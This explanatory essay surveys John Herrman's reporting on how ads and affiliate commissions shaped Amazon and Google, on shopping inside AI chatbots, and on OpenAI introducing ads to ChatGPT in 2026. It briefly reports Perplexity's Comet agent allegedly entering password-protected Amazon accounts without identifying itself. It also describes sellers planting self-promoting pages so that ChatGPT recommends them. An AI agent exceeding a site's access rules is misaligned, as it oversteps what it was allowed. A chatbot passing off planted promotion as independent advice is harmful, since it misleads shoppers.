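# John Herrman on advertising and shopping in AI chatbots

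## What ads and affiliate links did to Amazon and Google, in Herrman's earlier columns

John Herrman is the technology columnist at New York Magazine, which hired him in August 2022 (Roush, 2022, *New York Magazine hires Herrman to cover tech*). Before that, he covered the industry for the New York Times, co-edited the website The Awl and ran BuzzFeed's technology section. One of his subjects is how AI companies plan to make money from free chatbots. He took it up after writing about what ads and sales commissions had done to Amazon and Google.

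### How a free service earns money

Most free online services sell advertising. Under cost per thousand views (CPM), the advertiser pays for every thousand times the service shows an ad, whether or not anyone reacts. Under cost per click (CPC), the advertiser pays only when someone clicks. A million views at a CPM of $10 bring in $10,000. At 50 cents a click, a million views bring in that much only if 20,000 people click. Payment by view rewards a service for keeping people on the page, while payment by click rewards it for getting them to click on ads, for example by making the ads look like everything around them.

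An affiliate fee is a commission that a seller pays to whoever sent the buyer. A website puts a tagged link to a shop in its review, the shop's software reads the tag, and if the visit ends in a purchase (called a conversion), the website gets a percentage. Herrman's employer, New York Magazine, earns these fees through its shopping site, The Strategist. A writer who worked there recalled in Columbia Journalism Review that a good article could earn $13,000 and that the site netted about $14 million in 2018.

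Both arrangements give the service a second customer besides the user. Often this does no harm, because a person searching for a spatula and a company selling a good one want the same thing. Their interests conflict when the best answer is a cheaper product from a company that pays the service nothing, or advice not to buy. It then matters whether the user sees an organic answer, which the search engine returns without payment from the companies in it, or a sponsored placement, which an advertiser has paid for.

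Google's founders described this conflict before they started the company. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." When they typed "cellular phone" into their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked high because of PageRank, their method of measuring a page's importance by the links to it. They wrote that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers.

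In Brin and Page's stronger example, a major search engine then in use did not return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better organic result would have made the ad unnecessary, and the search engine might have lost the sale. Brin and Page accepted that some ads would always be worth buying, such as ads for genuinely new products. They worried more about quiet favoritism, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies, which users would find very hard to detect. Google did not become the transparent search engine run by academics that they proposed as a remedy.

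### Amazon: the store that other people run

Herrman opens *The Junkification of Amazon*, his January 2023 column, with a search for a spatula. He counted 81 things to click and buy on his first page of results, 29 of them some form of ad. Some brands were familiar, like KitchenAid, while others had names like IOCBYHZ and KLAQQED. Some listings shared the same photos under different names and prices. A shopper who can't tell these apart falls back on the star ratings, but most of those were between 4.6 and 4.9. Independent reviews were little help because many review sites, Herrman noted, just summarize Amazon's customer reviews to catch traffic from Google and, eventually, affiliate fees from Amazon.

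Sellers use the odd names because Amazon gives special privileges to brands with a registered American trademark, and a meaningless string of letters gets through the trademark process easily. Shoppers on Amazon choose by star ratings and position on the page, so an unpronounceable name does the seller little harm. Herrman had already written about these names for the New York Times in February 2020, in *All Your Favorite Brands, From BSTOEM to ZGGCD*.

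A change in what Amazon sells lies behind the names. Herrman wrote that for more than five years, a clear majority of the products bought through Amazon had come from outside sellers, who number in the millions. These sellers pay Amazon a commission and also pay it to store and ship their goods, which makes the goods eligible for Prime, Amazon's subscription with fast delivery. They buy ads as well, because a new product needs reviews to sell and buyers to get reviews, and sponsored placements bring in the first buyers. Sellers of established products have to keep buying ads too, or the products slip down the page. By Herrman's account, this income had outgrown Amazon's cloud-computing business and was quite profitable.

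The sellers also carry the risk. When dozens of companies try to sell dog puzzles and one succeeds, Amazon has collected fees from all of them. A shop that buys its own stock loses money on near-identical spatulas that nobody wants, while Amazon gets paid by everyone trying to be noticed among them. Herrman reads Amazon's retreat from its house brands in the same way. The company reportedly began trimming them in July 2022, partly under antitrust pressure, but also because it could often earn more by charging someone else to sell a cheap coffee grinder than by selling one itself. He concludes that Amazon has become an infrastructure provider, for which "selling things to people is everyone else's problem," and on that reading the junk in its search results is not a sign of failure.

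Herrman concedes that Amazon mostly works: prices are usually reasonable, the spatula arrives in a couple of days and returns are easy. His count comes from one search. He also cites Wall Street Journal reporting from late 2022 that customer satisfaction had fallen sharply, but the surveys behind it attributed the drop to pandemic delivery problems as well as poor search results and low-quality goods, so ads can't account for all of it. The column doesn't really answer a fair question from a commenter on the blog Isegoria, which reprinted its opening: "Junk compared to what?" The commenter thought Amazon was no worse than mail order had been.

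Herrman reports that Amazon publicly defends its marketplace by talking more about the sellers than about the search page. The company estimated in 2021 that marketplace activity had created more than 1.8 million American jobs, and it publicized sellers who had become millionaires. When Amazon raised sellers' fees in early 2023, they complained at length on its own forum, but few threatened to leave.

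### Google: the reviews that commissions paid for

In the spring of 2024, Herrman devoted a column, *How Product Recommendations Broke Google*, to the review sites he mentioned in passing elsewhere. It begins with publishers' financial troubles. Traffic from social media had dried up, the industry's bet on video was over, and ordinary ads paid badly. Product recommendations brought in steady money. Herrman cites a 2023 survey in which 41 percent of media companies reported drawing over a fifth of their revenue from e-commerce, a share few publishers could do without. To earn it, they needed readers from Google and, very often, commissions from Amazon.

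Herrman's best examples are Time magazine's Time Stamped and the Associated Press's AP Buyline. Both sites recommended credit cards, loans and insurance, where commissions can be very high. They recommended products freely, and AP Buyline's guide to the best Capital One credit cards enthusiastically endorsed nine of them. The two sites looked strikingly alike, and at least one writer appeared on both. Each carried a notice that its content was independent of the newsroom, because an advertising company called Taboola ran it. In 2023 Taboola had begun offering publishers a ready-made recommendation business, to which the publisher contributed its name.

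One of Herrman's sources, Gisele Navarro, helps explain why a name is worth so much. Navarro is the managing editor of HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers. In a 2024 post about what had happened to the site, she argued that Google let well-known publications rank near the top for almost any topic. Forbes, for example, had published thousands of articles about puppies and kittens to build its standing for pet insurance, and that section drew an estimated 1.1 million visits a month. A single anonymous source, a former employee of the publisher Dotdash Meredith, told her that the company practiced "swarming," which meant finding a small site that ranked well and burying it under ten of the company's own articles.

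In February 2024, Nieman Lab found Navarro's site, HouseFresh, at number 60 in Google's results. Its guide to budget air purifiers had ranked second since May 2023. After Google's March 2024 update, the guide appeared below sponsored placements, advice from 2016 on the question-and-answer site Quora, lists from big publishers and 64 listings from Google's shopping service. Navarro said the site had lost 91 percent of its search traffic. Many of the lists above hers included purifiers that cost more than $1,000, while HouseFresh's top budget pick cost $79. At HouseFresh's 3 percent commission, a reviewer earns $2.37 on the $79 purifier and more than $30 on one that costs over $1,000.

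Navarro is an interested party, since she was competing for the same clicks. HouseFresh also depends on affiliate fees, which complicates the title of Herrman's column a little, because the commission alone evidently doesn't ruin a review. The damage came from the commission together with a ranking system that gave more weight to a publication's name than to its testing. The easiest way to the top of the page was to lend out an established publication's name, and the sites that spent weeks testing purifiers lost the readers whose purchases had funded the tests.

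Google responded in March 2024 by announcing that from May 5 it would penalize "site reputation abuse," meaning pages that use a site's good reputation to climb the rankings. As first written, the rule covered only pages that an outside company had produced or published. HouseFresh thought this described Taboola's service exactly, but a publisher that did the same work with its own staff seemed to be exempt, and U.S. News & World Report was already advertising for an editor to handle 70 to 80 commercial updates a month. Google was also testing AI-written answers at the top of its results, which Navarro described in Herrman's column as "just shut-up-and-buy." The column also includes the line "Google is the affiliate site now." For budget purifiers, the AI answers offered three products, two of them sourced to Google's shopping listings.

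### Where Herrman and Doctorow differ

A commenter on Slashdot, a technology forum, noted the Amazon column's resemblance to *Tiktok's enshittification*, an essay that the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow had published days earlier on his blog Pluralistic. Doctorow uses "enshittification" to describe how platforms decline. A platform first treats its users well, until they are locked in. It then exploits them to attract business customers, and once those are locked in too, it takes the value back from everyone for its shareholders and finally dies.

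His main example is also Amazon. It once sold goods below cost and kept its search results clean, then offered sellers low commissions and a huge audience. By 2023, it was taking more than 45 percent of a seller's price in fees. He calls its $31 billion advertising business a payola scheme, in which sellers bid against each other for the top of the page. When he searched for cat beds, ads filled the whole first screen and made up half of the first five screens.

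Doctorow and Herrman describe much the same Amazon page but explain it differently. Doctorow argues that Amazon can make its search worse because shoppers have prepaid for Prime and sellers have nowhere else to go. Herrman sees that power too, but he stops short of calling it a "chokehold" and says that Amazon is in a good position to squeeze. His explanation rests mainly on the business Amazon has moved into, where more sellers mean more fees whatever shoppers think of the results. Doctorow expects the platform to die, or at least to drive its users past a breaking point. Nothing in Herrman's column requires that, and in his account a store could stay junky and profitable for a very long time.

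Herrman and Doctorow differ more on Google. In *Google is (still) losing the spam wars to zombie news-brands* (2024), Doctorow took up the HouseFresh story and blamed Google's leadership. Citing memos from the US government's antitrust case, he wrote that Google had deliberately worsened its search so that people would search more often and see more ads. He added that the 12,000 people it laid off could have checked the top review searches by hand. Herrman attributes much of the pressure to publishers, who turned to affiliate fees after earlier platforms let them down and filled Google's organic results with pages written to earn those fees. This can happen even if Google doesn't sell its organic results, as long as shoppers search there. Herrman's account therefore seems to me more useful for thinking about a service that promises to keep ads out of its answers.

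### Did the results get worse?

German researchers studied the pages that search engines return for product-review queries and found that higher-ranked pages tended to have lower-quality text, according to Fortune (2024). This evidence goes beyond anecdote and fits Herrman's account of Google well, but it doesn't show that the rankings once favored better pages.

The numbers for Amazon are shakier. Doctorow later claimed that the first result in an Amazon search costs on average 29 percent more than the best one, and that fees take 45 to 51 cents of each dollar a seller earns. When Michigan Public asked for his source, he cited a 2023 study from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research and advocacy group (*A theory why the internet is going down the toilet*, Michigan Public, 2025). The fee total is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it pays for warehousing and delivery,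 which a seller would otherwise have to buy elsewhere.

Search still works. The sociologist MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, observed that even his obscure queries are quite likely to turn up a useful link once he has scrolled past the ads and the AI Overview, the machine-written summary Google now places above its links. Obscure queries are an easy test, though, because hardly anyone earns a commission on them. The trouble Herrman described is concentrated in searches by people about to spend money.

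AI Overviews have since hurt the publishers who profited from the old arrangement. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025. Its complaint said the summaries had helped cut its affiliate revenue by a third, according to Adweek's *A Publisher Made Just $174 From AI Crawlers*. In *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*, Navarro's site traced the sources behind Google's summaries about air purifiers and found that 38.6 percent were product listings or publicity material, including sponsored reviews and press releases. Some of the summaries answered questions about purifiers that don't exist.

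## Shopping inside chatbots, 2024 to early 2026

Amazon added a chatbot called Rufus to its store in 2024 and retired it two years later. Herrman wrote about its retirement in *Why Amazon Put Down Rufus, Its Loyal AI Assistant* (2026), for Screen Time, his column at New York Magazine's news site Intelligencer. He grants that Rufus was a cleaner way into Amazon's listings, "effectively a search page with fewer ads and less noise," but he mostly found it more awkward than browsing the store and not much faster. When asked about Valentine's Day gifts, Rufus suggested flowers and chocolates, with links to buy some.

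Herrman argues that a company with a dominant product will be tempted to make any new technology serve that product. Rufus had to work inside Amazon's store, just as Microsoft's Copilot had to work inside Windows, and he thinks that "nobody wants an AI widget." By his account, AI shopping started to grow instead through ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people already used for other things and occasionally asked about products. Those chatbots use Amazon as one more source of data to summarize.

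Amazon, by contrast, estimated in the fall of 2025 that Rufus would bring in an extra $10 billion in sales a year, according to Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*. How much of that is extra depends on what the same shoppers would have bought without Rufus, and people who ask a store's chatbot about blenders are probably already close to buying one. Still, a feature that appears on hundreds of millions of screens can sell a lot even if shoppers aren't fond of it.

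It is also not obvious that the independent chatbots gave better advice. Soper and Day (2025) asked Rufus, ChatGPT and two other chatbots for gift ideas. Their headline, *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, suggests that the answers were unimaginative.

Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's replacement for Rufus, launched in the United States on May 13, 2026, and doesn't require a Prime membership or an Echo speaker, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). It can set price alerts and change delivery addresses. Herrman calls it "kind of the same thing, except chattier," and sees it as a trial run for a broader redesign by Amazon, which he says feels some pressure.

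### Whose bot may shop where

Some of that pressure comes from AI agents, programs that carry out a multi-step task for a user, such as finding a product and paying for it. Herrman's *The AI Shopping Wars Are Here* (Intelligencer, January 2026) describes independent merchants who were getting orders that seemed to come from Amazon, though they had never worked with it and some had deliberately avoided it. Amazon had copied their listings into Rufus, sometimes with a "Buy for me" button. When a customer pressed it, an Amazon bot went to the merchant's website, checked the price and availability, placed the order and handled the payment.

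Amazon said that the number of products available this way had grown from 65,000 at launch to over half a million. Herrman describes the order numbers as small and the practice as more unsettling than urgent, since merchants could opt out. But the head of one design studio received orders for products her studio didn't sell, and more than 180 businesses contacted her with similar experiences, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping*. Some merchants found AI-generated pictures and descriptions that didn't match their goods.

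In *The AI Shopping Wars Are Here*, Herrman is bothered that Amazon presents this as simply how shopping will work while suing a company that tries something similar on Amazon. The company, Perplexity, is an AI search firm whose browser, Comet, can shop for its user. In an example from *Humans Only*, an Intelligencer column on the lawsuit, the user types an instruction to buy a particular earbud on Amazon, and Comet opens a tab, runs the search and tries to find and click the buttons that put the earbud in the cart.

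Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI agent, Comet, was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site. In March 2026, a court found that Comet may have violated state and federal law by entering password-protected accounts, and the case went to a federal appeals court, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

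The two cases differ more than Herrman's comparison suggests. Amazon's bot worked from public listings, while Comet went into customers' accounts. But those customers had asked Comet to do so, whereas the merchants in Amazon's program hadn't asked to be included. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. Digiday puts its advertising business at $56 billion and describes it as built around shoppers browsing the site. An agent sent to buy one particular earbud doesn't browse, so sponsored placements would be worth less to the sellers who buy them.

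### ChatGPT starts recommending products

In August 2024, ChatGPT began giving links to online shops when a user seemed to want to buy something. Product listings followed in April 2025. A user could ask for "a quiet washing machine for a small apartment" and get a list of options with explanations, comparisons and links to buy, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT’s New Shopping Assistant Could Disrupt Google and Amazon Search* (2025). Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* said ChatGPT based its recommendations on product reviews, other data from the web and information it had about the user's preferences. In November 2025, OpenAI added a slower mode that asks the user clarifying questions, reads many sources and writes a buying guide, according to its *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025).

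Sellers, meanwhile, were working out how to write or place web content so that chatbots would mention or recommend their products, a practice called generative-engine optimization (GEO). Search engine optimization (SEO) is the older practice of getting pages to rank well on Google. *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) gives an example in which someone asked ChatGPT for the best SEO agency for cybersecurity companies. It recommended First Page Sage, which it said was "frequently ranked No. 1" in lists of such agencies. The source was a page on First Page Sage's own website explaining why it outranks its competitors. The firm had roughly 70 such pages, each tailored to get AI platforms to recommend the firm for a particular industry.

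OpenAI earned nothing from that recommendation, but it was still effectively an advertisement. Herrman found much the same problem in Google's unpaid results, and it may be worse in a chatbot. Google users can see that the top link belongs to the company it praises, while ChatGPT users get a confident sentence and have to click on the source to find out who wrote it. The trade has grown since, and by mid-2026 the SEO industry was "scurrying" to get AI search tools to recommend its clients' products, according to an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*.

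*ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that by September 2026, ChatGPT was drawing more of its product picks from "feed-integrated sources." A product feed is a file in which a shop lists its goods, prices and stock for other companies' software to read. Feeds should make prices more accurate, and they leave less room for tricks like First Page Sage's. But a shop writes its own feed, so a chatbot that relies on feeds gets more of its information from sellers and relatively less from people who have tested the product.

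### One purchase, from question to payment

On September 29, 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy products without leaving ChatGPT. At first, it covered single-item purchases from American Etsy sellers, and OpenAI promised that more than a million shops using Shopify's software would follow. According to OpenAI, the grocery service Instacart later became the first to offer the full shopping process, from meal ideas to checkout, inside the chat.

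Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for gifts for a ceramics lover, an example from OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT shows products from across the web, including an Etsy seller's bowl with a "Buy" button. The user taps the button and confirms the order, shipping address and payment details. ChatGPT sends the order to the seller's own system using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The payment is an encrypted token that works only for that amount and seller. The seller accepts or declines the order, charges the buyer through its usual payment provider, ships the bowl and handles any return.

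The seller also pays OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase, which the company called "small" without giving the rate. Shoppers pay nothing extra. Fortune (2025) noted that the fee would add to revenue while OpenAI was burning through many billions of dollars a year.

OpenAI promised that the fee would not affect its recommendations. It described the product results as organic, unsponsored and "ranked purely on relevance to the user," and said that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in them. But OpenAI also said that when choosing among shops that sell the same product, ChatGPT considers availability, price, quality, whether the shop is the primary seller and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled."

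If two shops offer the same kettle at the same price and only one has Instant Checkout, that shop, which pays OpenAI, may come first. OpenAI's stated reason, the user's convenience, is fair because buying in the chat takes fewer steps. The promise about product results also remains literally true, since the kettle is the same either way. But this preference resembles the small boost for friendly companies that Brin and Page worried about in 1998, except that OpenAI disclosed it. A shop that saw its competitor move up would have had good reason to sign up and start paying too, much as Amazon's sellers buy ads to keep their place on the page.

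Other companies wanted the same position between buyer and shop. In January 2026, according to aicentral's *The Checkout Wars*, Google presented the Universal Commerce Protocol, its own standard for shopping by AI agents, and Microsoft announced Copilot Checkout. Both promised that retailers would remain the official seller. Adobe had just reported that traffic from generative AI to shopping sites rose 693 percent over the 2025 holiday season.

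### What the recommendations were worth

HouseFresh, the air purifier site, earned a 3 percent commission from the shops it linked to. At that rate, whoever refers the buyer earns $3 on a $100 order, and the seller keeps $97 before its other costs. OpenAI's fee could have been higher or lower, so the 3 percent is only an illustration. Estimating how many conversations it takes to get one order is harder than calculating the commission.

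*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a study in the journal Marketing Science, provides the best evidence. It uses Google Analytics records from 973 online shops between August 2024 and July 2025, before Instant Checkout existed. The shops took in about $20 billion from 164 million transactions, of which roughly 50,000 came from people who had clicked a link in ChatGPT. At the end of that period, ChatGPT still supplied less than 0.2 percent of the shops' traffic, while Google's organic results supplied about 200 times as much. An increase of several hundred percent, like Adobe's, matters less when it starts from such a small base.

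The main analysis covers the last six months and adjusts for differences between shops, devices and months. Visitors from organic results on Google and other search engines were 13 percent more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links were 86 percent more likely. Only visitors from social media ads were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, by 53 percent. Revenue per visit followed the same order. A visit from organic search brought in about $1 more than one from ChatGPT, and a visit from an affiliate link brought in about $3.57 more.

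The gap between ChatGPT and organic search is not very robust. It lost statistical significance in five of the study's robustness checks and reversed in a sixth, though the reversed gap was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's visitors became more likely to buy over the year, but they spent less per order, which canceled part of the gain. ChatGPT did relatively well for complicated products, where there is more for a chatbot to explain.

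Earlier industry reports had been much more favorable to chatbots. One, from Seer Interactive, found that 15.9 percent of visits from chatbots ended in a purchase or other conversion, compared with 1.8 percent from organic search. The Marketing Science study deserves more weight because it is far larger and compares visits to the same shops. But it is biased against ChatGPT because it credits each sale to the last link the buyer clicked. If someone settles on a vacuum cleaner in ChatGPT and then finds the shop through Google, the study credits Google. OpenAI would also miss out on a commission for that sale if commissions were based on the last click, which helps explain why it would want the buyer to pay inside the chat.

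In the study's main six months, ChatGPT sent the shops 4.1 million visits, which led to about 44,000 orders worth $6.1 million. That is about one order per hundred visits, at an average of $137. A 3 percent commission would have come to roughly $182,000, or a little over 4 cents a visit. If advertisers had paid 50 cents per click, the same visits would have brought in more than ten times as much.

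OpenAI has since dropped Instant Checkout, as the research firm Forrester told merchants in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. ChatGPT continued to recommend products, but buyers went back to paying at the shop. The referral figures predate the feature and can't explain the decision by themselves, but they suggest how much buying would have had to move into the chat for a small fee to bring in much revenue.

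### Commissions compared with ads

Personalized ads arguably suit a chatbot better than commissions, for its users as well as its owner. Researchers cited in the Marketing Science study found that only 2.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations involve products someone could buy, and the company can't earn commissions on the rest. Commissions also tie its income to the answer, since it earns money from the products ChatGPT recommends. A service can label an ad and keep it separate without changing the answer. An ad based on the user's conversation may even be useful.

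Herrman's reporting on review sites supports part of this, because percentage commissions reward sites for recommending expensive products. A chatbot company paid the same way would have the same incentive, and users would struggle to notice its effect because they would see only the chatbot's recommendation and not the ones it replaced.

His reporting on Amazon is harder to reconcile with it. Amazon's sponsored placements were also separate from its organic results, and they still took over much of the page. A commission depends on a sale, so a chatbot that keeps recommending bad kettles will eventually lose buyers and fees, while an ad priced by the view earns money whether or not the kettle is any good. Keeping the ad out of the answer also doesn't remove the conflict that Brin and Page described, in which a good organic result makes an ad less worth buying. If a chatbot names the best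 kettle, other kettle makers have less reason to buy ads.

Personalization may intensify this. An ad based closely on a conversation is more likely to be relevant, and it reaches people when they have just explained what they need and are waiting for a recommendation. Herrman thinks people took their shopping questions to ChatGPT and Claude partly because these chatbots felt independent of the stores. Both ways of earning money rely on that trust, and ads can also do so in the other 98 percent of conversations.

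## How OpenAI came to put ads in ChatGPT, 2024 to February 2026

At Harvard in 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said he hated ads in general, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). He granted that ads had given the early internet a business model, but thought they "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company running the service. He called them a "last resort." OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026.

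Brin and Page had made much the same objection in 1998 and changed their minds too. During the dot-com bust, Google's investors pressed them to hire a more experienced chief executive. They chose Eric Schmidt, who hired Sheryl Sandberg to design an advertising program. By the time Google went public, the founders were telling shareholders that ads made the search engine more useful, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

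### From last resort to business plan

In December 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of ads, while a company representative said there were "no current plans" for them, according to Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024). OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that October and was losing billions of dollars a year. Its revenue came from businesses and from consumers who paid $20 a month for a better version of ChatGPT, and it covered the cost of serving everyone else.

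Smaller chatbots had ads before ChatGPT did. Perplexity started experimenting with them in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Ads later appeared in Amazon's Rufus and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search.

In 2025, Fidji Simo joined OpenAI as CEO of Applications, which put her in charge of its consumer products. She had run Instacart and, before that, had helped build Facebook's advertising business. Arena's *How Sam Altman learned to stop worrying and love advertising* also points to the hiring of Kate Rouch, another former Meta executive, and counts 630 former Meta employees among OpenAI's 3,000. That is about a fifth of the staff, but it proves little by itself, since many Meta engineers never worked on ads. Simo's appointment is better evidence that OpenAI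 was moving toward advertising, and so is Altman's change of tone. In October 2025, he said, "I love Instagram ads."

One explanation for the reversal was money. OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025, and Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, took its turn to ads so soon after calling them a last resort as a sign of financial pressure. On this view, Altman was fairly consistent, because he had never ruled ads out and OpenAI now needed its last resort.

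The other explanation is scale. Mobile Dev Memo, a site about the advertising business, argues that ads earn more than any other source of revenue for a product that could reach billions of people. The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business, cites the investor Marc Andreessen for a similar view and jokes that founders go through four stages: they say they hate ads, vow never to run them, meet with their finance chief and investors, and launch a supposedly useful ad product.

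If OpenAI needed ads only to cover its losses, it could stop adding them once it had enough money, but it has no such stopping point if it wants the most revenue its audience can provide. Mobile Dev Memo's argument explicitly assumes a company that is trying to maximize revenue. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a large part of its critics' dispute is over whether it should be such a company.

### What OpenAI promised

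On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription that went on sale in the country the same day. The more expensive Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would remain ad-free. OpenAI had first tried Go in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, according to Willison (2026).

Axios reported in *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* (2026) that the first advertisers paid premium rates. Snyder, writing for an advertising trade association, reported in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that some of the world's largest advertising groups had signed up.

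OpenAI's example of an ad involved cooking. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for recipes. ChatGPT writes its answer, and OpenAI's ad system looks for a suitable ad by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has reacted to. If several ads fit, the system picks the one most relevant to the chat. The user then sees an ad for, say, a meal kit in a gray box marked "Sponsored" at the bottom of the answer. The advertiser later gets totals, such as how many people saw the ad and how many clicked it.

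OpenAI set several rules for this system:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI says it optimizes for what is most helpful to the user.
- Every ad carries a label and stays visually separate from the organic answer.
- Advertisers cannot see a user's chats, chat history, memories (facts that ChatGPT stores about the user) or personal details.
- Ads stay away from sensitive contexts, and users under 18 do not see them.

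The first rule matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to check. According to Schneier on Security, many users believed even before the launch that they had seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's assurances did not convince them, and they had little other evidence to judge by.

The privacy rule keeps conversations from advertisers, but OpenAI still uses them to choose ads. Battelle, a longtime writer on the search business, summed up the arrangement in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) as a promise not to sell users' data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally." Advertisers can also learn something from a click. If a company's ad runs only beside conversations about debt, the company can guess that a visitor who clicked on it had been discussing debt, even though OpenAI has shared no chats.

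The label could also become less noticeable. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the colored background behind Google's ads faded to white, while the "sponsored link" label became a yellow "Ad" badge and then small bold text. Google kept labeling its ads, but they came to look much like its organic results. The writer thought OpenAI's gray box was barely distinguishable from the start.

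None of these rules limits how many ads OpenAI may show. The number of ads was much of the problem on the Amazon page Herrman described. Too many ads could make a chatbot tiresome to use even if it labeled every ad and kept them all out of its answers.

The launch was modest. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* found the ads familiar and banal, although some appeared under the first answer in a conversation. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* ranked possible formats from obvious (banner ads) to hidden (commercial messages woven into the answer), and put OpenAI's ads at the obvious end.

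Months earlier, *If we use AI to make decisions for us* (2025) had dismissed banner-style ads for ChatGPT because advertisers would value them by views and clicks, as on any news site or blog, which would waste whatever was special about the chatbot. The essay considered alternatives such as sponsored prompts, in which a food company might pay for ChatGPT to suggest "Explore sandwich ideas with Kraft." OpenAI's first ads were close to the kind the essay had ruled out, perhaps because such ads were the easiest to keep separate from the answers.

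OpenAI was already considering more ambitious ads. In January, Simo wrote that users might soon see an ad and "directly ask the questions you need to make a purchase decision," as quoted in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This could help someone comparing meal kits, but it would strain the separation between ads and answers, because the user would be getting answers from the ad. Battelle noticed that OpenAI had also reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways of selling ads. He expected ChatGPT's ad business eventually to "make Instagram look tame," and compared its launch with the early ads on Google and Facebook, which had looked just as harmless.

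### How much each free user would have to bring in

OpenAI said ads would help pay for the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, which require costly infrastructure to serve hundreds of millions of people. It said ads would also allow it to improve these versions, and its January announcement promised "fewer usage limits." Free users could avoid ads by paying for an ad-free plan, or by turning the ads off and getting fewer messages a day.

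A rough estimate of ad revenue per user helps in judging this argument. The New Republic put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, and Mobile Dev Memo put it at 900 million. If we assume that 5 percent of the larger number pay for an ad-free plan, 855 million people could see ads. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ad revenue for 2026 was expected to be in the "low billions" of dollars. If that means $2 billion, OpenAI would have to earn about $2.34 from each of these users over the year, or about 20 cents a month.

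Ad revenue of $2.34 per user a year seems very low. At $10 per thousand views, each view earns one cent, so a user would have to see 234 ads a year, or four to five a week, to bring in that much. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, about as much as 41 such users would bring in through ads.

But the test covered only the United States. If a tenth of those 855 million people lived there, each would have to bring in more than $23, which at the same CPM means seeing over six ads a day. To reach $2 billion, OpenAI would need to charge much more than a $10 CPM, show a lot of ads or expand quickly to other countries. The first advertisers paid premium rates, but advertisers keep paying such rates only if the ads work.

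OpenAI would have found it much harder to earn the same amount from commissions. At a 3 percent commission, it would have needed to bring shops about $67 billion in sales to make $2 billion. The shops in the Marketing Science study took in $6.1 million from visitors sent by ChatGPT over six months. Those shops are only a small part of online retail, but such a large gap helps explain why OpenAI did not rely on Instant Checkout alone.

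Even $2 billion would not have paid for the free service. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cited a projected loss for OpenAI of $14 billion, seven times as much. Covering all of it would take about $16 a year in revenue per free user. A weaker form of OpenAI's argument is still reasonable, since any ad revenue makes it easier to give people more messages or a better model. But ChatGPT had been free without ads for more than three years because investors covered the cost, so the practical question was how long they would continue.

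### Google or Facebook?

In an interview with Heath (2026), published two days after the first ads appeared, Simo said ChatGPT's ads would work much more like Google's than like the Facebook system she had helped build. A search engine sells ads based on what someone is looking for at that moment. A person who searches for running shoes sees ads for running shoes, and Google gets paid if the person clicks and leaves. Facebook uses what people have done before to guess what they might want, and the longer they stay, the more ads it can show them.

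ChatGPT's ads combined elements of Google's and Facebook's approaches. Matching a meal kit to a question about recipes resembles Google's. Using past chats is closer to Facebook's, and those chats may reveal more about users than either company can learn, because people explain their problems to a chatbot in full sentences. Instagram, which Altman cited favorably, belongs to Meta and works the way Facebook does. Simo's comparison describes the first ads fairly well but leaves out the use of past chats, which most worried critics.

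Simo also told Heath that ads would provide only a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever." Heath thought this claim deserved testing because OpenAI was considering going public. If the claim is right, OpenAI should have less reason than Facebook to let advertisers' interests shape its product. But ads are also a minority of Amazon's revenue, and its search pages are still full of them.

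### Rivals and a resignation

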